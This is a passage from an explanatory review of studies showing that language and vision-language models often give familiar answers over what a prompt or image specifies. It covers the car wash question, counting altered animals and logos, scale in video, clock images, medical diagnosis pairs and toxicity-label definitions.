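People also over-applied the conditions. On the same 100 scenarios, the human judges chose the required option 96.5% of the time when the condition held and 9.8% when it didn't, a selectivity of about 87 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched this. The human figure is probably too high, because the researchers used the same judgments to decide which scenarios to keep.

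Misses were concentrated in the 16 scenarios of the car wash type. The ten models averaged 73% correct on these and 92% or more on each of the other four types. GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time on the car wash type but had no misses on the others. Over-application varied less, from 19% to 28% across the five types.

### What happens when the prompt states the condition

With the condition stated, all ten models chose the right option at least 95% of the time. Llama 4 Scout improved most, from 80.4% to 96.7%. With an irrelevant clause of similar length instead, its accuracy was 80.6%, so the improvement came from the content of the condition. Most of the errors on these short questions therefore came from failing to infer the condition.

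The remaining errors, 0% to 5% depending on the model, look like overrides. This rate is low compared with the rate for programs in which + meant minus, probably because being told that a couch is too heavy to carry fits what a model has learned about couches, while swapping the signs contradicts what it has learned about arithmetic.

Stating a related fact helps less than stating the condition. In one of Jo's experiments, the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was at home and her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway, but the model still had to work out why the car's location mattered. It recommended driving to the car wash in 6 of 20 trials, compared with none of 20 without those details.

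### How the study's conclusions changed

The first version of *The Model Says Walk* drew several stronger conclusions than the revision. It reported that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal. To measure this, Li and colleagues replaced either the phrase about distance or the phrase about washing the car and recorded how much the log-odds changed.

The revision reports separate results for three ways of replacing the phrases, and the ratio depends heavily on which one is used. For GPT-OSS-20B, it was 1.3 with a blank, 2.2 with a vaguer phrase and 14.7 with a phrase that had the opposite implication. The original range closely matches the results for opposite phrases, where "100m" became "100km" and washing the car became buying a coffee. Moving the car wash 100 kilometres away is an extreme change, so a large effect is unsurprising. The revision uses the ratios only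 to rank the two influences, and with vaguer phrases the ranking was reversed for GPT-OSS-120B, where the goal mattered more than the distance.

The first version also reported that no model exceeded 75% on HOB, counting a prompt as correct only if all ten answers were right. But that score included prompts with no implied condition. On the basic prompts that had one, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.5% by the same standard.

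The revision also reversed a finding about the strength of the misleading cue. Initially, accuracy did not rise steadily as the cue got weaker, and the researchers took this as evidence against direct competition between the cue and the condition. The revision compared 19 scenarios, each with a strong, medium and weak cue, and average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1% to 84.3% as the cue weakened. Twelve of the fourteen models followed this order. These results fit the additive account much better.

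The first version also emphasised large gains from hints. A small hint, such as drawing attention to the car, was associated with a rise of 15.3 percentage points in strict accuracy. The effect was smaller in CORE-100, even when the condition was stated outright. Stating it raised accuracy by about 6 points on average across the ten models, compared with adding the irrelevant clause, and most of the gain came from the three models that missed conditions most often. The two figures are not directly comparable because they use different questions and scoring.

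### Prompts that ask the model to find the condition

If a model has learned that a car wash needs a car but does not use that fact, a prompt that directs it to the goal first might help. Jo tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the car wash 100 metres away and 20 trials per prompt. The main prompt used STAR (situation, task, action, result), a framework for answering interview questions.

| Added to the question | Recommended driving |
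|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0% |
| The role and details about the user and her car | 30% |
| The role and STAR | 85% |
| The role, STAR and the details | 95% |
| All of these and further background | 100% |

The step where the model described the task seems to have mattered most. In all 17 successful trials with the role and STAR alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three failures as getting the person there. Once the model has written that the car must go, it can use that statement in the rest of its answer.

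The STAR prompt can lose its benefit inside a longer prompt. In a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) found that the short STAR prompt succeeded in all 100 trials. When the same framework was part of a commercial interview coaching app's prompt, more than 60 lines long, it succeeded in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. The app's prompt also told the model to begin with specifics, which encouraged it to answer before reasoning. One reply began with "Walk" and then correctly worked out why the car had to be there.

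Both studies by Jo asked only about a trip that needs the car, so a prompt that made the model recommend driving everywhere would have scored just as well. The follow-up tested three conditions but not the bare question, so its perfect score does not show how much STAR contributed on the newer model.

Li and colleagues found that this kind of scoring can mislead. When models were prompted to list the conditions necessary for the goal, Llama 4 Scout's strict accuracy on all of HOB rose from 51.2% to 57.8%. But its accuracy fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on the basic prompts where a condition applied. The overall gain came from prompts without the condition, where accuracy rose from 28.4% to 58.2%. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of prompt, so the gain was not an artefact in every model.

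They then used CORE-100 to test three prompts on four models. One prompt asked the model to think step by step, another to list the necessary conditions, and the third to break the goal into steps. Selectivity fell in six of the twelve combinations of prompt and model. Only one improvement remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. DeepSeek R1's selectivity rose by 4.1 percentage points when it was asked to break the goal into steps.

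Asking GPT-5.4 to list conditions barely changed its miss rate but increased over-application by 4.9 points. The miss rate could have fallen further, since more than half of the model's answers to the car wash type still failed.

A fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most important resource or place was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1's over-application rose by 31 points, while its misses barely changed. A one-sided test that counted only misses would not have detected the increase. These results cover only one wording of each prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 had no misses to correct, so they do not rule out a better prompt.

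*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reported more encouraging results on SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The prompts include numbers that invite calculation, and models were less likely to identify the problem and refuse when a prompt contained more of them. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score, 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%.

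These figures do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers selected requests that a strong model had already handled incorrectly. Many failures were not due to missing knowledge. In cases where four models had noticed a problem but complied anyway, they identified it correctly more than 90% of the time when asked a separate question without the original task.

Instructing the models to check whether the task was feasible substantially raised scores in both models the researchers tested this way. But every SaliTrap request is impossible, so its scores don't measure whether the instruction also makes models reject feasible requests. The CORE-100 results give good reason to check this before relying on such a prompt.

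### Newer models and a famous question

By spring 2026 the car wash question was well known, so some models may have learned its answer in training, as with the surgeon riddle. Even so, the retests gave mixed results.

*The Carwash Test* (Horrocks, 2026) covered 20 runs in nine consumer systems in March, and roughly half of the systems failed. The May follow-up, *The Carwash Test, Part II*, brought the total to 89 runs, of which 34 failed. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended walking with thinking switched off, but only GPT-5.4 did with it on. Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly when they could decide how long to think. Qwen3.6-Plus failed in all three of its modes.

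The four GPT models gave the same wrong answer, word for word. Horrocks suggests that they share a response path, in which case the failures are not independent. GPT-5.2 also answered correctly with thinking off when reached through Microsoft Copilot, although that prompt instructed it to use only its own reasoning. Most settings had a single run on each date, so chance may explain some of the differences. The question was also worded more loosely than the original. It stated that the car was dirty but not that the user wanted to wash it.

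In April, DeepSeek R1 reached the correct answer in its written reasoning, then treated the question as a riddle and switched its answer to walking. In May, it still described the question as a riddle but kept the correct answer. Mistral's earlier default model was right in two of three modes, but its replacement, Medium 3.5, was right in none.

Results also depend on which models a tester includes. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, an undated poll of 35 models, 22 recommended walking and 12 driving. In another undated Opper poll of 25 models, 17 recommended driving and 8 walking.

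Less familiar versions give better evidence of whether a model can infer the condition. In the July tests, Li and colleagues asked whether to walk or drive across the street to get new tyres put on a car. The average model recommended driving only 46% of the time. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 16 scenarios of this type correctly every time, so their success extends beyond the famous question. The latest dated tests are from July 2026, so it is unclear how well the models of late 2026 handle unfamiliar versions.

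## Pictures that depart from the usual count or size

The reader has to infer the condition in the car wash question, but a picture can show an unusual fact directly. If a picture shows a dog with five legs and the question asks how many legs the dog has, the answer specified by the picture is five, which anyone can check by counting, while the familiar answer is four.

A *vision-language model* is a language model that also accepts images. It divides a picture into small squares and converts each square, or group of neighbouring squares, into a list of numbers. The language model processes these lists, called image tokens, together with the words of the question. The learned prior can therefore affect the answer as it does with text alone.

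When such a model answers four, either its image tokens are too coarse to represent the fifth leg, or they represent it well enough and the model overrides that information with the usual count.

### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, altered pictures of things with well-known counts. To make the animal pictures, they had o4-mini list 100 common species and Gemini 2.0 Flash draw each one from the side, then add a leg. They checked the results by hand and kept 91 in which the extra leg was clear, 23 of birds with three legs and 68 of mammals with five. They also used image generators to alter logos on cars and shoes, and wrote programs to draw the pictures for five other tasks.

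Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 were tested with neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The table gives averages for the five models.

| Task | Example of an alteration | Correct answer | Familiar answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | A dog has a fifth leg | 2% | 94% |
| Logos | An Adidas shoe has a fourth stripe | 6% | 93% |
| Flags | A flag has one star too many | 9% | 89% |
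| Chess pieces | One piece is missing from the starting position | 26% | 68% |
| Game boards | A Sudoku grid has an extra row | 2% | 93% |
| Optical illusions | Two circles that are equal in the famous version differ in size | 24% | 76% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern of the others | 22% | 43% |

The exact figure for animals is 2.12%. The row for optical illusions covers only the altered versions. The published average for all seven tasks, 17.05%, also includes the original illusions, for which the familiar answer is correct. Without them, the average would be about 13%.

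The patterned grids are a different kind of test because the researchers invented the patterns, so no model could have learned them in training. The "familiar" answer here is the number that the surrounding cells suggest. Song and colleagues would call this an acquired shortcut.

All five models named everything correctly and gave the correct counts in 66 unaltered pictures, so they knew the objects and their usual counts. This does not show that they can count, because recalling that a puma has four legs gives the same answer as counting the legs in the picture.

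People who saw an altered picture of an animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 94% of the time. When they saw it for only a fifth of a second, they were right 50% of the time and gave the usual number 34% of the time.

Extra instructions hardly helped the models. Asking them in a follow-up to double-check their answers raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 19.75%, and telling them to answer only from what was visible raised it to 18.92%. GPT-5, a later 2025 model, averaged 31%. It counted chess pieces correctly 85% of the time but animal legs only 5%.

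### Results from 2026

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) built a test from 554 pairs of pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. They kept most of the counts small so that counting itself would be easy. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning switched off. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the usual pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the usual pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right.

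The models chose from four options, and 77% of their errors on altered pictures were the usual count. If they had guessed at random among the three wrong options, about a third of their errors would have been the usual count. The multiple-choice format does not explain the errors, since accuracy was similar, at 46.8%, when the models supplied the number themselves. People scored 97.5% on the altered pictures, but their score is based on the majority vote of 25 people per picture, which is usually more reliable than one person's answer.

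Models overlooked missing parts more often than added ones. When an animal or object was missing a part, such as one of an animal's four legs, the models gave the usual count 64–67% of the time, compared with 22–36% when the picture had extra parts.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Vo and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model in each of two older families, and the larger one gave the familiar answer more often in both. For Qwen2.5-VL, the rate was 53% with 7 billion parameters and 68% with 72 billion. In CounterCount, larger open-weight models did better than smaller ones in every family except Gemma 3.

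The most recent scores on the 2025 questions come from *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, November 2026), which used 128 of the questions to test a method for improving an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B. The unmodified model scored 74.7%, compared with 62.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 50.8% for GPT-6 Luna. These scores are far above the 2025 average of 17%, although the smaller sample may contain a different mix of tasks. Nobody appears to have published results for the most capable models of late 2026.

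### Poor eyesight or an override?

The distribution of wrong answers is one clue. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B to count the black squares in a grid, a kind of picture that has no usual count. There were 58. The model read the picture as 72 image tokens, each covering an area larger than one square, and its answers in ten runs ranged from 52 to 64. When the researchers changed the model to read the same picture as 2,115 tokens, it answered 58 in all five runs.

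Poor visual perception scattered the answers here, whereas 94% of the answers about altered animals in the 2025 test gave the usual number of legs. The models in that test may still have failed to detect the extra leg, just as a person who sees a dog in the distance assumes that it has four legs. In the additive account, a blurred picture gives the specification less weight, so the prior has more influence on the answer.

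Giving the 2025 models a hint showed that they both defaulted to the usual number and had trouble counting. Vo and colleagues showed o4-mini two labelled examples, one with the usual number of legs and one with an unusual number, and told it that the next animal had an unusual number. The share of answers giving the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but only 8% of the answers were correct. The hint mostly replaced one wrong number with another, which suggests that o4-mini could not count the legs reliably. With the same prompt, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%, so it could count the legs in many of the pictures it had got wrong before.

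They also cropped the pictures to the part to be counted. Across the seven tasks, this raised average accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut familiar answers from 76% to 35%. Recognising the subject therefore seems to trigger the familiar answer, although cropping may also leave more image tokens for the counted part. Alzahrani and colleagues kept their pictures the same size and blurred everything except the counted parts. Accuracy rose by only 4.3 percentage points, perhaps because an unblurred leg or feather still reveals the kind of animal. Warning the models that some pictures were altered also added 4.3 points, and turning on reasoning in four models added 3.8.

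In another experiment, Vo and colleagues checked whether information about the extra leg reached the language model. They trained a simple classifier on the image data inside a small model, LLaVA-OneVision. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95% accuracy, but the full model answered four for 99% of the five-legged ones. The classifier may have relied partly on traces left by the image editor, much as the X-ray network did on a metal token. The full model also scored only 66% at telling four plain rectangles from five, so familiarity with animals cannot explain all of its errors.

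### Rings, stripes and legs

Zhang and colleagues separate the two causes more directly in their case studies. They changed the internal numbers of Qwen3.8-27B in two ways. One change gave the model a finer view, as if the picture had been larger. The other built in a counting procedure, which favours what the picture shows over the typical value. The table gives the number of correct runs for four altered pictures. The last row combines the results for Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra.

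| Model or change | Audi logo with five rings | Adidas shoe with four stripes | Bird with three legs | Wolf with five legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Enlarged picture, unchanged model | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Finer view | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Counting procedure | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Both changes | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
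| Four closed models | 9 of 21 | 4 of 21 | 0 of 21 | 3 of 21 |

The wolf picture is the clearest case of the model not seeing enough detail, since the finer view solved the problem and the counting procedure alone had no effect. The Audi logo most clearly shows the familiar answer overriding what is in the picture. The finer view raised the number of image tokens on the logo from 21 to 84, but the model still answered four every time. In one run, the unchanged model named the brand, wrote that its logo has four rings, and then counted "1, 2, 3, 4".

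Both problems seem to have affected the model's answers about the Adidas shoe. In one run, the unchanged model wrote that a typical Adidas logo has three stripes and raised the possibility that this one had four. It then reported seeing "three diagonal stripes". In another run, with the finer view, the model said it would count what was visible and again counted three. As with the altered puzzles, a model can mention the unusual possibility in its reasoning and still give the familiar answer.

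The bird is harder to classify because either change usually fixed the error. The leg was apparently clear enough for a model to detect by counting carefully, but not to outweigh the expectation that birds have two legs.

In one of the seven runs with both changes, the counting procedure led the model to overcount. It reasoned that it should not assume the standard number of rings in the Audi logo, then answered six. A paired test with an ordinary Audi logo would show whether the procedure also makes the model report extra rings there. The researchers mostly chose pictures on which their method had corrected the model, so these cases show that both causes exist but not how common each one is.

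### When the prompt gives the scale

A model's answer for a length or a speed can fall anywhere between the specified value and the familiar one, so it can show how far the model follows the specification. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given*, mentioned earlier for its changed units, measured this with a video test.

A video from one camera does not show how large things are, because a toy car close to the camera can look the same as a real car further away. The prompt therefore has to give a real measurement, such as the diameter of a ball. Multiplying all the measurements in the prompt by the same factor multiplies the correct answer by that factor, and the prompt still fits the video.

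The study asked 159 questions with the measurements multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 100. For each question, it fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the answer against the logarithm of the factor. The steepness of this line is the *response slope*, *s*:

answer ≈ answer at the true scale × factor^*s*

The slope is 1 if a model follows the stated scale and 0 if it ignores it. At a slope of 0.7, a tenfold increase in scale multiplies the answer by 10^0.7, or about 5. Averaging the logarithms of the specified and usual sizes, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 respectively, gives the same result.

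| Model | Median response slope | Effect of a tenfold change |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 0.69 | 4.9 times |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.71 | 5.1 times |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.71 | 5.1 times |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.71 | 5.1 times |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.83 | 6.8 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.86 | 7.2 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.90 | 7.9 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.94 | 8.7 times |

The researchers ran these tests in August 2026, when several of the models were about a year old. All eight models were most accurate at the true scale. The prompt told them to trust the stated measurements even when these differed from typical sizes, so the implausibility of a billiard ball more than a metre wide did not justify a smaller answer.

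Slopes varied widely between questions, which the medians do not show. Depending on the model, 16% to 39% of questions had a slope below 0.5. When the prompt gave a speed or an acceleration and asked for the size of an object, six of the eight models had slopes below 0.4. Usual sizes are likely to interfere most on these questions, because the models have learned how large common objects are.

The median slope was 0.42 for ordinary internet footage and 0.93 for clips without a background, so a tenfold increase in scale multiplied the answer by about 2.6 and 8.5 respectively. This agrees with the results for cropped pictures, but the clips came from different sources and may have differed in other ways.

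To check whether the models understood the physics, the researchers asked two of them for ratios instead of lengths. For example, a sliding block's mass does not affect how far it slides, so the correct ratio is 1 when only the mass changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered all 87 questions in which nothing should change. But when they had to estimate such lengths in metres from the video, before and after the change, Gemini's two estimates differed by more than 10% in 95% of cases and Qwen's in 77%.

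Another control gave the same measurement in a different unit, such as 10 mm instead of 1 cm. Unlike the redefined units in the text-only tests, this does not change the task. Only 13–30% of the two models' answers stayed the same, and 40–58% changed by more than a factor of two. Their measurements were therefore unreliable even without a conflict between the stated and usual sizes, so not every wrong length in this test is due to a learned prior. But random errors alone would not explain why all eight models typically changed their answers too little.

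A training experiment suggests how such a prior can form. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on simulated videos with exact answers. Training only on videos at their true scale lowered the model's slope on new simulated videos from 0.66 to 0.18, although it made the model more accurate at that scale. Training that also included other scales, with the answers adjusted to match, raised the slope to 0.92. If the stated scale never conflicts with the usual one in training, a model can do well by learning typical sizes and ignoring the prompt.

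### Clocks at ten past ten

Image generators sometimes draw the familiar version of an object instead of the one the prompt specifies. While making their test, Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five circles in its logo, and it often drew the usual four. Another common example is that image generators fail to draw a wine glass filled to the brim, but nobody appears to have published a study of this as careful as those on clocks.

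Most watches in advertisements show 10:10. Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* explains that sellers choose this time because it makes a watch more attractive to buyers. *It's Always 10:10* (2026) measured how strongly this pattern carries over to image generators by asking them for three clocks without giving a time. In 67% of the pictures, all three clocks showed 10:10.

The study then tested prompts for clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. Twenty current models got all three right in only 34% of pictures when the prompt gave the times in digits, and in 30% when it described the positions of the hands in words. When the prompt also included a drawing of a clock face with the hands in place, the figure rose to 75%. The models could usually draw the hands correctly when they had a drawing to copy, so a lack of drawing skill explains only some of the failures.

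These percentages count every wrong time as a failure, not just 10:10. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (November 2026) reports how often 10:10 itself appeared when prompts asked for various times. It appeared in 26% of pictures from Flux.1, 34% from Stable Diffusion 3.5, 47% from Gemini Nano Banana and 48% from Flux.2. The newer Flux model produced it almost twice as often as Flux.1.

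## Diagnoses, labelling definitions and business documents

Tests published in 2026 looked for similar failures in medicine, the labelling of online messages and business documents. A wrong diagnosis or a softened contract clause is harder to notice than a clock that shows the wrong time. Professional tasks also leave more room for disagreement about the right answer than a question about π does.

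### A diagnosis that depends on one detail

Psychologists use the term *Einstellung effect* for sticking with a familiar method when a problem calls for a different one. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looks for something similar in language models, using 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. Each pair has a control case and an altered case with a different intended diagnosis.

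One pair of cases describes a 22-year-old smoker with sudden, stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. Someone in his family has had a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. In the control case he has also had one himself, and the diagnosis is another pneumothorax. In the altered case he has had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. Part of such a clot can travel to the lungs, so the intended diagnosis is pulmonary embolism. The model in the published example diagnosed pneumothorax both times.

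The cases come from DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patient records. Chen and colleagues kept only records in which the correct diagnosis and its closest alternative had almost the same probability. They then used a language model to replace the detail that favoured the correct diagnosis with one that favoured the alternative. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged every altered case, and the researchers kept a pair of original and altered cases only if at least two models judged that the altered case now pointed to the alternative. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and found 96.1% of them sound.

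Even so, some altered cases have more than one reasonable answer. A past clot makes an embolism more likely, but it does not rule out a collapsed lung in a young smoker with a family history of the condition. A doctor would order a scan before deciding, but a model taking the test has to give a diagnosis without one.

### How often the diagnosis stayed the same

The main measure is the *bias trap rate*, which counts only pairs in which the model got the control case right:

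bias trap rate = pairs in which the model repeats the control diagnosis ÷ pairs in which it diagnosed the control correctly

The rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 60.9%. The table covers seven of the fifteen language models. The last three columns are shares of the pairs with a correct control diagnosis, and the last two follow from the published accuracies.

| Model | Control case correct | Old diagnosis repeated | New diagnosis correct | Some other diagnosis |
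|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 60.9% | 20.5% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 29.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.1% | 54.2% | 25.6% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 43.5% | 29.5% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.5% | 43.3% | 28.1% | 28.5% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0% | 66.1% | 15.9% | 18.0% |

All of these models date from 2025, so the rates describe an earlier generation.

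A model that narrowed every case down to the right two diseases and then picked one at random would repeat the old diagnosis in half of the pairs where it got the control right. The excess over 50% is therefore a better sign of a pull toward the old diagnosis than the rate itself. Excluding cases where the model gave some other diagnosis, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the old one 75% of the time, GPT-5 64% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 59%. The excess is large for Gemini but modest for Claude.

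A correct control diagnosis also shows only that the model can recognise the control disease, not that it can recognise the rival. The judging step offers some reassurance. Two of the three judges had to agree, so at least one of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro must have approved each pair. Yet both models often missed the new diagnosis when they had to find it themselves, much as GPT-4 usually had the rule for base 9 right but often failed to apply it. However, agreeing with a proposed diagnosis is easier than finding it, and a model may agree too readily.

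The measure also doesn't establish that the repeated diagnosis is the more familiar one. The best evidence for that comes from differences between diseases. Rates were consistently high for conditions such as pulmonary embolism and early HIV infection, which share symptoms with more common problems such as flu and anxiety. A more direct test would build every pair in both directions. If models have learned to favour pneumothorax, they should wrongly keep it far more often than they wrongly keep pulmonary embolism.

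Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the errors of three reasoning models, and human experts checked a sample. In just over 35% of GPT-5's own errors, the written reasoning never mentioned the decisive detail. In 43% it mentioned the detail without analysing it properly, and in 22% it explained the detail away. Failure to notice the detail therefore accounts for a minority of these errors, as it did with the altered logic puzzles.

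### Whether larger models do better

Chen and colleagues conclude that size does not protect a model from this error. They also suggest that larger models are easier to mislead because they have stronger priors, but their figures support this less well. Among the Qwen3 models, the rate fell from 54.2% at 14 billion parameters to 43.5% at 32 billion and then stayed level at 235 billion. In Lingshu, a family of medical models, it rose from 36.7% at 7 billion to 54.2% at 32 billion. But the smaller Lingshu model diagnosed only 15% of the control cases correctly, so its rate is based on a small and probably unusual selection of pairs.

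The suggestion about stronger priors relies mostly on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best control scores and rates above 50%. Their developers have not published the models' sizes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of the lowest rates. Medical training did not reliably help either, since Baichuan-M2-32B had the highest rate.

### A procedure that compares the evidence

The proposed remedy, ECR-Agent, puts Qwen3-32B through a fixed procedure before it settles on a diagnosis:

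1. The model lists five candidate diagnoses. Separately, it summarises the patient's symptoms and history and marks each item as present, absent or not mentioned.
2. The system searches medical sources for details that distinguish the candidates from one another.
3. It works backward from each disease to the signs that the disease should produce, and notes which of them the description lacks.
4. It gives each candidate a score, in which *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed weights: score = *a* × matching details − *b* × conflicting details − *c* × missing signs
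5. The model makes the final diagnosis from the scores, its initial candidates and similar cases it has already solved.

In the chest pain example, the past thrombosis matches an embolism and counts against a pneumothorax. The lack of a scan showing a collapsed lung also counts against pneumothorax. However, the original case still influences the procedure. Its published list of evidence includes a personal history of pneumothorax as a match, although the altered patient has only a family history.

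ECR-Agent lowered Qwen3-32B's bias trap rate from 43.5% to 33.8% and doubled the share of pairs with both diagnoses correct, from 11.9% to 24.2%. Most of that gain came from higher accuracy on the control cases, which rose from 40% to 69%. Among pairs with a correct control diagnosis, the share with the right new diagnosis rose only from 29.5% to 34.8%, and the share with some other wrong diagnosis rose from 27.1% to 31.4%.

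The comparison also favours ECR-Agent because, unlike the other systems, it had stored experience from 853 training cases in which GPT-5 corrected its mistakes. Without that experience, it got the new diagnosis right in 35.9% of eligible pairs, slightly more than the full system. The training cases therefore seem to have improved diagnosis in general, while the step-by-step comparison of evidence accounts for the better handling of the changed detail.

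Letting several copies of a model discuss each case helped less. MDAgent, an existing system that does this, lowered Qwen3-32B's rate to 40.3%, but the model's accuracy on control cases also fell, to 29.7%. If all the copies share a prior, discussion may only make them more likely to agree on the familiar diagnosis.

### When a label already has a meaning

Unlike a medical description, which supplies evidence, a labelling task supplies a definition. Companies and researchers now use language models to label large collections of text, for instance by marking which messages are toxic. The meaning of "toxic" depends on the purpose. A game company may want to catch any disruptive message, while a policy on hate speech covers only attacks on people because of their race, religion or another part of their identity. An insult about someone's poor aim would count as toxic for the game company but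 not under the hate speech policy.

When a user defines a label, the model should apply that definition, but it may be swayed by what it has learned to associate with the word. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, measured this conflict in nine models released between 2023 and early 2025, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The models labelled samples of 1,000 messages from each of five collections, drawn from social media, online games, news comments and forums. Each collection had its own definition and existing labels to compare with the models' answers.

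The researchers estimated how close a model's own concept of toxicity is to a given definition. They asked the model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then used six text-comparison programs to score how close the explanation was in meaning to the official definition. The average score is the *definition-specific familiarity*, or DSF. Anyone can calculate it from a few prompts, before labelling any messages.

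Across 54 combinations of model and collection, models with a higher DSF tended to label more accurately when the prompt gave only the task's name. After the researchers removed average differences between collections, the correlation was 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62). Measures of how well a model could reproduce the messages correlated slightly negatively with accuracy (−0.15 to −0.19). Models therefore seem to benefit from starting with a similar concept, but not from having memorised a collection's text.

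The analysis did not separate DSF from general ability, though. A more capable model may write an explanation closer to the official definition and also label messages more accurately, without the first causing the second. Casanova and colleagues acknowledge that they found a correlation and that proving a cause would require changing a model's concept while keeping everything else the same.

### How much a fuller prompt corrects

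The researchers next gave the models more help, such as the official definition, four labelled examples or both. This corrected only 34.8% of the initial errors. The share corrected ranged from 27.8% for Qwen2.5-72B to 44.2% for Mistral-Small-24B, and it did not rise steadily with model size.

That average probably includes some prompts with the wrong definition. Each model's rate is based on a number of errors that is a multiple of eight and almost eight times the number the model made at first. This suggests that the researchers pooled eight kinds of prompt, only five of which used the right definition, examples or both.

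Other published averages allow an estimate of the effect of the right definition alone. The labels are yes or no, so every changed label either corrects an error or creates one.

1. Without a definition, the models got 80.3% of labels right and 19.7% wrong.
2. The right definition changed 11.3% of all labels and raised accuracy to 82.0%, a net gain of 1.7 percentage points.
3. Corrections and new errors therefore add up to 11.3 points and differ by 1.7, which gives 6.5 points of corrections and 4.8 points of new errors.
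4. As a share of the initial errors, the corrections come to 6.5 ÷ 19.7, or 33%.

The right definition fixed about a third of the errors, close to the pooled figure. But it also made about 6% of the correct labels wrong, which cancelled most of the benefit. Counting only corrected errors would not show this, just as a one-sided test of the car wash question does not detect over-application.

Errors made with high confidence were the hardest to correct. The models stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Fuller prompts corrected 51.8% of errors with confidence of 60 to 70, but only 20.8% of those above 90. The additive account predicts this if stated confidence reflects the strength of the prior, because the same definition then has to outweigh a stronger prior.

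Casanova and colleagues also tried correcting the models over three turns, adding examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider. This fixed 18.7% of errors, but only 8.5% of those made with high confidence. A user who notices a wrong label may therefore do better to start a new conversation with a fuller prompt than to keep correcting the model in the same one.

Some of these apparent errors may come from the labels rather than the models' priors. People disagree about what counts as toxic, and the labels in a collection do not always match its stated definition. A model that followed the definition exactly would be marked wrong where the two differ.

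### Deliberately wrong definitions

In another experiment, the prompts contained definitions from other collections. The next table shows how the models responded, with narrower definitions toward the top. "Excess labels" are the percentage points by which a definition made the models mark too many or too few messages.

| Definition in the prompt | Labels changed | Excess labels | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
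|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 11.3% | reference | 82.0% | 88.1% |
| Hate speech, from Fox News comments | 17.5% | −7.2 | 82.6% | 90.6% |
| Hate speech, from Twitter | 23.1% | −12.1 | 78.5% | 88.1% |
| Toxicity, from the GameTox collection | 15.4% | +0.5 | 79.6% | 86.5% |
| Offensive language, from Twitter | 10.9% | +5.1 | 81.9% | 89.1% |
| General toxicity | 9.2% | +8.8 | 81.1% | 85.0% |
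| Gaming toxicity | 13.3% | +13.1 | 76.4% | 88.5% |

The models used the definitions, marking fewer messages when the definition was narrow and more when it was broad. Accuracy changed much less, which Casanova and colleagues take as a sign that the models' own concepts still influenced the labels.

Much of it has a simpler explanation. More than half of the messages in every collection are labelled harmless, and in two collections more than 90% are. A message that thanks someone for a good game is harmless under most definitions of toxicity, so a model could follow the wrong definition perfectly and still match most of the labels.

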